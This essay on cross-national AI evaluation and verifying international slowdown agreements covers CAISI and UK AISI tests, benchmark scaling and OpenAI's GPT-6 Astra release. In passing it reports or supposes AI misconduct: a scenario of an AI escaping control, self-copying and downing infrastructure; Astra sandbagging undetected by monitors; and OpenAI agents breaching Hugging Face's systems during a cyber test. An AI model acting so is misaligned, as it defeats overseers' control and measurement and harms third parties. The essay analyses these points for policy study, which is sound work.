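# Why states evaluate one another's AI models

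## What it means for one state to evaluate another's AI models

In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing body within the US government, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an AI model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models in capability.

A cross-national evaluation is a structured test that one state runs, or has someone run for it, on an AI model from a developer in another country. The developer is whoever trains the model, which today is usually a company but could be a state project. The testing state may want to know what the model can do, how it tends to behave, or whether some claim about it is true. It may want the answer for its own use or to settle something with the other state.

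CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluates both American and foreign models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work for the British government and has tested DeepSeek V4 Pro as well. An Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reports that CAISI has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and stopped publishing its research. Its published evaluations of Chinese models carry the old name.

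### What a test measures

Evaluators separate capability, which is what a model can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers both for a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. One test, ExploitBench, gives the model a vulnerable version of the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw. The model must then build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic.

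Those scores measure capability. CAISI also used ten of the same tasks to test at what point a model would refuse to continue. GLM-5.2 never refused, although it turned down most requests in a separate set that openly stated a malicious purpose. Refusal is a propensity, and it can be easy to undo. Anyone with a copy of the model's parameters can remove the refusals, so CAISI treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

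Most capability tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine, covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The choice of benchmarks strongly affects the results. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, where the model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI built PortBench and has kept it private, which makes it a held-out test, one whose tasks developers have not seen and so cannot have trained a model on.

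To get from many scores to a single figure, CAISI borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is then

p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has an even chance of solving it. CAISI fits all the abilities and difficulties to the whole table of results at once, giving each of the five domains equal weight, and reports ability on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out at about 800 and GPT-5.5 at about 1,260, so on any given task GPT-5.5 had odds more than ten times as high. The closest match for DeepSeek V4 Pro among earlier OpenAI flagships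 was GPT-5, then about eight months old. That interval is the lag: the time between the release of a leading model and the release of a rival's model that matches its score.

Scores also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, extra training and computing time a tester uses to try to bring out everything a model can do. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai publishes for mathematics problems, and found that scores on its mathematics benchmarks were 5–10% lower without it. In the same assessment, CAISI tested the capabilities of three American models with their system-level safeguards off, so that refusals would not lower the scores. A capability score is therefore a lower bound, since a better prompt or more computing time might raise it. A low score can also come from sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, whether the developer arranges it or the model does it unprompted.

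The tests an outsider can try depend on how the developer has released the model. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers without sending any queries to either company. A closed model stays on machines the developer controls, and outsiders use it through an API, an online connection that carries questions to the model and returns its answers. CAISI accessed the OpenAI and Anthropic models this way. Developers may also have models they use only inside the company, for instance in their own research. Outsiders cannot download these or buy access to them, and may not know they exist.

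### The reasons in Scher and Thiergart's report

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, write that countries may want to evaluate each other's models for reasons such as "ensuring AI capabilities progress is moving slowly or asserting some quality about a model". States also test foreign models for other purposes, such as early warning of threats.

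The sentence comes from Scher and Thiergart's survey of ways to verify international agreements about AI. They define verification as any process or tool that gives one party to an agreement more confidence that another is keeping it. They aim to show how countries could check claims about each other's AI development and use, and they focus on a bilateral agreement between the United States and China. They appear to think such an agreement may become necessary. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the report goes further and restates the institute's view that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, though Scher and Thiergart present the report as their own opinion and not their employer's.

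A test cannot by itself "ensure" that progress is slow, because measuring a model does not affect how fast its developer builds the next one. A commitment to go slowly might slow progress, and tests let the other side check whether that commitment is being kept. In one scenario that Scher and Thiergart describe, an AI system escapes its developer's control and causes hundreds of deaths. The United States and China then agree to restrict new training runs, but each worries that the other will keep racing. Regular tests of each side's best models would give some evidence of whether it was complying. A sharp jump in scores would suggest a breach, while flat scores would be mildly reassuring. Scher and Thiergart prefer testing in one respect to the more common proposal of counting the computing power used in training, because tests measure capability directly and computing power is only a proxy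 for it.

The checking need not be mutual. In another scenario, an American company working with the US government has built a system that can do almost all remote work, and the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips. China threatens war, and the two sides agree that China will do most of the verifying, to confirm that American AI development is moving slowly.

"Asserting some quality about a model" is vaguer, because "quality" can mean a property, such as being unable or unwilling to help someone build a biological weapon, or merit, as in the claim that one country's model is better than another's. Scher and Thiergart probably mean a property. They write elsewhere in the report of measuring "the desired model property", and their examples of behaviour that states might want to confirm include abiding by international agreements and not launching a military first strike. They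 also warn that current evaluations cannot reliably establish such propensities. Governments, however, have so far published mostly about merit. In its 2025 report on DeepSeek, for example, CAISI found that the company's models were behind American ones in performance, cost and security.

The two meanings call for different evidence. To show that one model is better than another at a task, a tester needs scores from the same test under comparable conditions. To show that a model cannot do something, the tester has to argue that no prompt, tool or further training would bring out the ability. Failed attempts cannot fully prove this, because a capability score shows only the minimum a model can do.

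In both cases somebody has usually made a claim before the test begins, and it matters who made it. DeepSeek's own technical report put V4 Pro roughly level with American models about two months old, whereas CAISI found a gap of eight months. DeepSeek's claim was a company's, addressed to customers and investors as much as to governments. Under an agreement of the kind that Scher and Thiergart discuss, the claim would come from a government answering for its national project, and a false statement would breach the agreement. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of legal instruments, defines evaluation as measuring what a model does and verification as checking whether a claim about it holds. An evaluation can serve verification only if the claim is precise enough to check. For example, "our progress is slow" can't be checked until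 the parties have agreed on a test and a rate.

### Four routes to a foreign model

A state's testers can gain access to a foreign model in four ways. They can act without the developer's consent, by downloading open weights or by buying access to a closed model as any customer would. Allied governments can cooperate. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews joint exercises in which the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have done so. A government can also legally require tests as a condition of access to its market, and Scher and Thiergart list the EU's AI Act among the rules that include external evaluations. Finally, rival states can negotiate an agreement to allow each other's tests.

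These routes differ mainly in whether the state being evaluated consents. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar criterion to sort ways of detecting forbidden training runs and secret data centres. Some methods need little or no access from the suspected state, while others need its approval.

Scher and Thiergart's scenario is the negotiated agreement. They assume strong political will among the great powers, on the scale of the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001 but worldwide, and that a state might spend billions of dollars on cheating. Others who have studied this route are fairly hopeful. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report that makes deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions, finds that verification of many possible agreements looks feasible. It estimates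 that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

In their published tests of Chinese models, the American and British governments took the route that needs no consent. Besides the two DeepSeek evaluations and the one of GLM-5.2, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in November 2025. UK AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because each was a candidate for the strongest open-weight model at hacking when it came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) differs slightly because it covers a model that the public could use but not yet download. Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, but the weights were not due until later that month.

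When a tester downloads a model's weights and runs them independently, the developer cannot see the questions or swap in a different model halfway through. The tester can still make errors in setting up the model, and CAISI guarded against them with GLM-5.2 by first reproducing some of Z.ai's published results. But a tester who relies on downloads and purchases sees only what the developer has chosen to release. That is enough to judge a product on the market, but it may not be enough to judge whether a rival is moving slowly, because the model that matters most could be one that the rival uses only internally. Scher and Thiergart think that intelligence agencies could often infer the existence of a much stronger model from its effects on the economy or the military, but that its use in AI research or cyber operations would be hard to spot from outside. They also mention, as a stopgap, stealing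 a model through espionage and testing the copy.

An agreement could in principle open internal models to inspection, which is its chief advantage over the tests that governments run now. It also brings problems that testing a downloaded model avoids. The inspectors would need proof that the model in front of them is the one the other side actually trained or uses. The inspected state would want to protect its model's weights, and the inspectors would want to protect their test questions. Scher and Thiergart expect that the developer would have to take part but would not have to be honest, if the hardware running the test were secure against tampering by a state. They doubt that existing chips are that secure, and think a fix could take several years. They observe that outside evaluations of closed models currently rest almost entirely on trust that the developer is not trying to deceive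 anyone.

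## How these evaluations differ from a developer's own before release

A developer that tests its own model before release usually wants to know whether the model is safe to sell and what protections it needs. It chooses the test, runs it on a model it built, and acts on the result itself. A state testing a rival's model has much less control over this process, so a method that works well for a developer may not work for the state.

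### Thresholds set in advance

Some developers publish the rule for their decision before they have the test results. Such a rule, called an if-then commitment, specifies a level of dangerous capability and what the company will do if a model reaches it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, has two levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical model could open new ones.

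OpenAI promises not to release a model it rates High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a model it rates Critical, the promise also covers development, whether or not the company plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

Setting the rule beforehand makes it harder for a company to choose a convenient standard after seeing the scores. An early reader of the first version welcomed this in the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, but worried that a model could plausibly kill everyone without reaching Critical in any category. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic of the later version objects that "sufficiently minimize" is too vague to mean much, since it would be the right standard for any dangerous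 capability. So the commitment is fairly specific about what triggers a response, but leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion over what the response should be.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached Critical in cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks, at every level of severity and without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

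Before it had confirmed that Astra met the threshold, OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that fell short of stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, including during training. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so.

Astra earned full marks on ExploitBench, the browser test that CAISI also uses, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that this score may be inflated, because the model may have learned about some of the flaws in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw described to it and instead broke in through a different one it recalled from 2024. OpenAI therefore built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and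 August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI's experts also gave Astra widely used, well-protected software to attack in a laboratory. They supervised the model for safety but offered it no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that release. It also broke the defences of an operating system within 12 hours.

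Results from Irregular, an outside security company, were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Because OpenAI defines Critical in terms of hardened targets, these results left some doubt about which label applied, and OpenAI chose the stricter one.

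OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. It released the model on September 3, with the most advanced cyber functions initially limited to a small group of testers. Vetted defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. When OpenAI asked Astra to build attacks that demonstrate a flaw, the model completed 2.4% of the tasks under ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, according to the system card.

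These precautions have drawbacks even if the label is right. OpenAI expects its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work defending computer systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. The breach took place in July, when OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation. Her article also shows that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework while applying it to Astra. A company can change a promise it made on its own, but a state that has signed an agreement would need the other side's consent to change the rule.

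A result can also stop a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public.

### When the developer invites a foreign government in

UK AISI's tests of American models fall between a developer's own tests and tests between rivals. The tester belongs to a foreign government, but the developer supplies the model willingly, often before release. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* presents the institute's work as a way to check companies' claims, help companies improve their safeguards and keep governments informed. The institute does not certify models as safe, because it considers the science too young for that.

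UK AISI's best-known result of 2026 concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7. UK AISI had access to the model before deployment. Its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how the model performed on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and UK AISI estimates that it would take human experts 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

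The network in the test was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no human defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, and could not say whether it would succeed against good defences. Mythos Preview also failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems along the way, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial ones.

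Anthropic then gave the institute a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, a difference as large as the one between the earlier version's three successes on The Last Ones and the newer version's six would arise by chance more than a third of the time, even if the two were equally good at the test. The Cooling Tower result makes real improvement more likely, since no model had completed that test before. UK AISI concludes that a new version of an existing model can change the institute's estimate of what the best models can do, even when no new model is released.

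OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, matching the older version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* recounts a related dispute about how much the Anthropic model changed. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview dangerous enough to start an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of cyber tests and that its launch had caused no catastrophe. UK AISI's figures support the claim of similar ability for the older version of Mythos Preview, but they can't settle the claim about catastrophe because they come from undefended networks.

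UK AISI responded differently from Anthropic. It used the result to advise British organisations to install security updates, control access and keep thorough logs, and pointed them to a scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber security authority, with which it works. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also affected the institute's estimate of the pace of progress. In February it had calculated that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, and both models came out well above that trend. UK AISI tracks the rate to help governments prepare.

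A foreign government that tests a model before release has time to prepare for its capabilities. It also gets an assessment from people who don't profit from the model's sales. State testers can use secret knowledge about weapons and attackers that a company may lack. UK AISI counts this among the special advantages of government evaluation. A tester that gives the same tasks to models from several companies can also measure a trend better than any of those companies could alone.

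The developer still controls what the testers get and when. UK AISI estimates that a quick automated check takes one to two weeks including the report, while a thorough study with outside experts can take several weeks. With Astra, it ran short of time and, according to the Astra system card, could not complete its tests of how easily overseers can monitor the model when it acts as an agent. In up to 80% of cases on long cyber tasks, it also lacked the summaries of the model's reasoning that it intended to use for monitoring. There is no sign that OpenAI withheld anything on purpose, but a foreign government in this position would struggle to tell an accidental gap from a deliberate one.

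### Comparing the tests

The table compares these two kinds of test with a test between rivals who have agreed to slow down. When a state tests a model without an agreement or the developer's help, the main differences are that it can test only released models and that it uses the results to inform its own policy.

| | Developer before release | Foreign government with the developer's help | Rival states under an agreement |
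|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | What safeguards does this model need? | What can this model do, and what should the country prepare for? | Is the other side keeping the agreement? |
| Comparison made | A fixed threshold | Earlier models and human experts | The other country's models and an agreed pace |
| Who is assumed honest | The developer | The developer, at least in supplying the model | Neither side |
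| Tester's access | Weights, internal versions and versions without refusals | What the developer grants, often briefly | What the agreement allows |
| Decision that follows | Release, restrict or delay | Preparations at home and feedback to the developer | Stay in the agreement, demand an explanation or leave |
| Cost of overestimating the model | A late release and blocked legitimate work | Money and attention spent on an exaggerated threat | A false accusation that may end the agreement |
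| Cost of underestimating it | A dangerous model with weak safeguards | A country caught unprepared | One side slows down while the other races ahead |

Showing that a model exceeds a fixed threshold is easier than showing the limit of what it can do. To place Astra above the threshold, OpenAI needed only to show that the model could do certain things, and a few successful attacks were strong evidence. The scores are lower bounds on the model's capability, which is enough for that purpose. A state checking an agreement usually wants to know that the other side's best model can do no more than the test showed, and a lower bound cannot establish that.

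Developers face the same problem when they decide that a model is below a threshold. OpenAI rated Astra High rather than Critical in biology because the model fell short on all four of OpenAI's current tests for Critical. Several of those tests used a version of Astra trained to help with everything, so that refusals would not lower the scores. The conclusion is reasonable if OpenAI tried hard to get good scores. It had a reason to try, because it would share the blame for a disaster.

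Measuring pace also requires tests that can still distinguish one model from the next. Astra's full marks on ExploitBench do not prevent OpenAI from calling it dangerous, but if two models both score 100%, the test cannot show whether one is far ahead. UK AISI had this problem with Mythos Preview, which solved all six of the longest tasks in the institute's set of narrow cyber tests. The testers limit how much text a model can process on each task to keep results comparable over time, knowing that this understates what it can do. A developer checking for danger would want to remove that limit. Rivals checking each other's pace would need to test with the limit, to compare results over time, and without it, to look for hidden strength.

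OpenAI could act on suspicion when it announced that it could not rule out Critical, because the delay and inconvenience fell mainly on the company and its customers, and it could lift the restrictions later if they proved unnecessary. A government that treated "cannot rule out" as proof of cheating would be accusing another state, which might respond by resuming the race. But if it waited for certainty, it could fall months behind. The agreement would have to settle in advance how much evidence justifies an inspection or a withdrawal. The threshold could sensibly be lower for an inspection, which is easier to undo than a withdrawal.

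### Where trust in the developer comes in

A developer's test works because the people running it want to know the answer, or at least bear the consequences of getting it wrong. But *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, points out that companies face a conflict of interest when they develop, run or interpret tests of their own products, especially if a regulator will use the results. Outside testers can have a similar conflict if they depend on the companies for future business.

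Some of OpenAI's practices help limit this conflict. It published its threshold before it tested Astra, hired Irregular to run separate tests, and released the model to users who may discover abilities it missed. But OpenAI still chose much of the evidence. For some of the new biology tests, it set provisional pass marks after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The company acknowledges that the marks were difficult to set, and a government negotiating with a rival would probably want a say in them.

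Between rivals, the most basic worry is that the developer will supply the wrong model. The two versions of Mythos Preview show how much the choice of version could matter. Anthropic told UK AISI that it was providing a newer version, but a state trying to make its progress look slow could hand over an old one. The inspectors might then measure that model perfectly but learn nothing about the one in use. Proving that the tested model is the right one is a separate technical problem, which testers can mostly ignore when the developer is cooperative.

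The state could also supply the right model but make little effort to bring out its abilities. One of OpenAI's biology tests shows how easily this could change a result. Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about laboratory know-how, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level, but it had refused to answer many of the questions it didn't get right. OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%, and treated the model as above the warning level. This adjustment is deliberately cautious and may overstate what Astra knows. A developer that preferred a low result could report the 63% without falsifying any answers.

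The browser attack shows that results can also depend on how much effort goes into a test. OpenAI gave Astra web access, its highest reasoning setting and up to 64 helper agents, and the first success took 29 hours. A test that ended after a day would have recorded a failure. Even a willing developer may not always get full effort from the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when told to deliberately underperform, could do so without the company's monitors noticing.

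Thurnherr and colleagues suggest giving publicly accountable government bodies a larger part in tests where the risks are high and commercial incentives are misaligned. This makes sense when the government and the developer have different interests, as a regulator and a company often do. It does not help much in the situation Scher and Thiergart describe, where the government plays a major role in the project and any cheating has a state's resources behind it. Replacing the company's testers with officials of the same country would leave another state with the same reason to doubt the results.

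The inspecting state would therefore have to use its own testers for the elicitation. For UK AISI, that includes looking for ways around a model's safeguards. Thurnherr and colleagues note that the developers of some tests need to be able to fine-tune the model (train it further themselves) if the people who might misuse it could do the same. The inspected state would have to open its most valuable model to this work, and the inspectors might still miss something. UK AISI says it is a long way from being able to claim that it can get as much from a model as a determined user could, even with developers who are trying to help.

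## Checking that a rival's AI progress is slow

Two rivals that have agreed to slow AI development would test each other's models mainly to decide whether to keep doing so. Scher and Thiergart argue that such tests could ease a race by building trust that everyone is keeping the agreement. In their argument, both governments think fast AI development is dangerous, and each would slow down if it were sure the other was doing the same, but would rather race than slow down alone. Neither can see the other's best models, so a promise alone gives little assurance. Testing those models gives each side evidence of the other's pace, and both can keep going slowly as long as the results suggest that the other is complying.

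How sure a government needs to be depends on what it stands to lose. Suppose that slowing down, compared with racing, gains it *b* if the rival is also slowing and costs it *c* if the rival is racing. If *p* is the probability that the rival is slowing, then slowing down is worthwhile when

p > c / (b + c)

If being left behind would be four times as bad as a shared slowdown would be good, a government has to be more than 80% sure that its rival's AI progress is slow before it slows its own. Testing the rival's models helps if the results can raise the government's confidence from below 80% to above it.

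This reasoning fails in a strict prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In that case *b* is negative, and even certainty that the rival has slowed would not make slowing worthwhile. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the idea to American AI companies, none of which can slow down alone without falling behind. Between states in this position, tests could work only as a deterrent. Each side would hold back because it expected the other to resume racing after a bad result, and tests would have to be frequent enough that a side that cheated would gain little before the next one.

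Nobody knows which description fits the United States and China. *Plan A*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, assumes that both would slow down if they could do it together. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario in which American officials come to see in the late 2020s that AI development is out of control, but analysts keep warning that China will carry on if the United States slows down alone.

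### Mutual slowing and one-sided checking

Scher and Thiergart's first scenario, in which an escaped AI system causes hundreds of deaths, contains all four steps. It takes place in the late 2020s, when AI already does a large part of AI research and each government has merged its companies into a national project. The escaped system copies itself onto rented servers and takes down critical infrastructure before anyone can delete it. Both governments treat this as a warning and negotiate limits on new training runs, which could range from a mild slowdown to a full halt. They use the time to work on technical safety and help society adapt.

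In this scenario, either government can respond to a suspicious result by speeding up again, and both have just seen what a race might lead to. A mistaken accusation would be harmful, but the accused state could answer it by allowing another test.

The second scenario, where China checks an American project, leaves less room for error. China fears an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that they far exceed human ability. The United States, which holds most of the chips, slows down because China threatens war, not because it expects China to overtake it. The agreement might also give China access to the previous generation of American models or some of the economic gains. Scher and Thiergart set this scenario in early 2026. That date has passed without any such agreement, but a large imbalance in chips could produce the same situation later.

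If the United States breached the agreement, China could not respond by racing, because it would lack the computing power. Its main remedy would be the war the agreement was meant to prevent. A false alarm would therefore be very dangerous, but a missed breach might leave China permanently behind. The inspectors would have a motive to distort the result, because reporting a breach could win China further concessions. The United States would probably want both sides to see the scores and how the inspectors had obtained them.

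### Why testing is more direct than limiting compute

Scher and Thiergart prefer tests over limits on computing power, or compute. This makes sense because developers keep finding better algorithms and data, so a later model can match an earlier one with less compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls this an increase in software efficiency.

Suppose two states freeze the size of their largest training runs, and efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years, a run at the limit is equivalent to one using g^t times as much compute at today's efficiency. After two years, that is 9 times as much compute if *g* is 3, and 36 times as much if *g* is 6. To keep capability constant, the two states would have to cut the limit to a ninth or a thirty-sixth of its original size over the same period.

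Negotiators would not know which estimate to use for how fast AI efficiency improves. Epoch AI estimates efficiency by combining data on models' capabilities with records of their training compute, then statistically separating the effect of efficiency from that of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives higher estimates than earlier work, though they are broadly consistent with it. Small disagreements matter because the gains compound, so doubling the annual factor quadruples the total gain after two years. The rate might also fall under an agreement that limits compute, since researchers need compute to test new methods.

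An inspector who enforced a compute limit by measuring only the size of training runs would have missed much of AI's progress in 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that leading systems went from about 5% to 25% that year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The best score on FrontierMath, which consists of advanced mathematics problems, rose from about 10% to 25%. These gains came largely without bigger training runs. Developers improved the models' reasoning through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

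Compute limits still have an advantage over tests, because inspectors can count chips before anyone trains a model on them. A test requires a finished model, so it can reveal a breach only after it has happened. A state could also pass every test while stockpiling chips to speed up its AI progress later. Tests are therefore better suited to checking whether a compute limit is working than to replacing it.

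### Measuring the pace

A single benchmark is a poor speedometer, because models soon reach the top of it. Ho and colleagues get round this by placing many benchmarks on one scale, much as CAISI does with individual tasks. They model the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b describes how sharply scores rise as capability does. If two models have never taken the same test, the scale can still compare them through other models that overlap with both. Ho and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

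On the original scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The 95% confidence interval is 0.45 to 0.67, so even with years of data from many developers, the rate is uncertain by about a fifth in either direction. Inspectors under an agreement would have a few models from one country and only months to notice a change.

In a hypothetical case, an agreement allows 5 index points of progress a year, but one state secretly continues at 15. Each test has a standard error of 1.5 points. Inspectors compare every new result with a baseline test from the start of the agreement, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1 points. They raise an alarm if the measured gain exceeds the allowed gain by more than two standard errors.

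| Months after the baseline | Expected excess over the allowed pace | Excess in standard errors | Chance that this test raises the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 points | 1.2 | 21% |
| 6 | 5 points | 2.4 | 64% |
| 9 | 7.5 points | 3.5 | 94% |

If the errors follow a normal distribution, a state keeping exactly to the allowed pace would set off the alarm a little over 2% of the time at each test. A cheating state would probably pass the first test. The inspectors would almost certainly notice by nine months, but by then the state's progress beyond the limit would equal eighteen months of permitted progress. Averaging four independent tests on each occasion would halve the error, so the inspectors would get as clear an answer after three months as they otherwise would after six.

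Averaging removes only random error. If the inspectors underestimated the models' abilities by the same amount in every test, the error would cancel out, because they are measuring change. It would not cancel out if their methods improved between tests, which would look like progress, or if the tested state hid a little more ability each time. But the state would benefit from a high baseline, since that leaves it more room to grow. It might therefore be most willing to help the inspectors bring out a model's abilities at the first test and least willing afterwards.

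#### Tests that are too easy or too hard

The same formula shows how a saturated test hides progress. A small gain in capability raises the score by an amount proportional to s(1 − s), where *s* is the current score. At a score of 95%, the same gain raises the score about a fifth as much as it would at 50%, and at 99% about a twenty-fifth as much. A state whose AI was improving rapidly could therefore appear to make almost no progress on an old test. Very hard tests have the opposite problem, since scores stay near zero until models suddenly begin to solve the tasks. Ho and colleagues suspect they have overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

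Epoch AI finds that some benchmarks distinguish between models over a much wider range than others. Inspectors would want several of those, with new tasks ready before the old ones ran out. They would also need to place the new tasks on the old scale, perhaps by giving both sets to an open-weight model that neither side could alter. The method would have to stay fixed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records that its index changed to a different kind of statistical model in November 2026. A research group can reasonably make such a change, but doing so halfway through an agreement could make a compliant state appear to be cheating unless someone recalculated all the earlier results.

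A single number can also hide where a country is making progress. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. A state could stay within its overall allowance and still advance quickly in hacking or in automating AI research. An agreement aimed at those dangers would need to measure each ability separately, although each narrower measure would use fewer tasks and so be less precise.

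#### Capability that arrives in jumps

Developers improve their models in jumps, and may work for months before finishing one that is much better. Suppose an honest state in the invented example makes its whole year's permitted progress with a single model, finished after three months. It has gained 5 points when the line allows 1.25, so it is 3.75 points over. The cheating state would be only 2.5 points over on the same date. An annual allowance would avoid this false alarm but give a cheat more time. Requiring states to announce new models in advance could help inspectors tell the two cases apart.

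Some jumps in measured capability come from how the test is scored. The Last Ones, the simulated network attack that UK AISI uses, has 32 steps. If a model had to complete every step, and its success at each were independent of the others, it would finish about 3% of the time with 90% reliability per step, 19% with 95%, and 52% with 98%. Steady improvement would look like a sudden breakthrough to anyone who counted only completed attacks. UK AISI also records the average number of steps completed, which should rise more smoothly.

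Jumps in the underlying capability are harder to deal with. Scher and Thiergart think AI systems that contribute heavily to AI research might one day produce decades of progress in months. Tests every three months would then be much too infrequent, and any delay in interpreting the results could use up most of the warning time.

#### What recent measurements show

In the best recent attempt to measure a change in the pace of AI progress, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had far deeper access to Anthropic than a rival would get. It investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. As the blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. The published version left out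 some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. If a cooperative company's acceleration is this hard to measure precisely, an agreement could not sensibly depend on small differences between an allowed pace and a measured one.

The meaning of benchmark progress is also disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the length of the real tasks OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. He has little comparable data from Anthropic, so his finding does not refute METR's. But it suggests that two governments could agree on benchmark scores and still disagree about whether anything dangerous had sped up.

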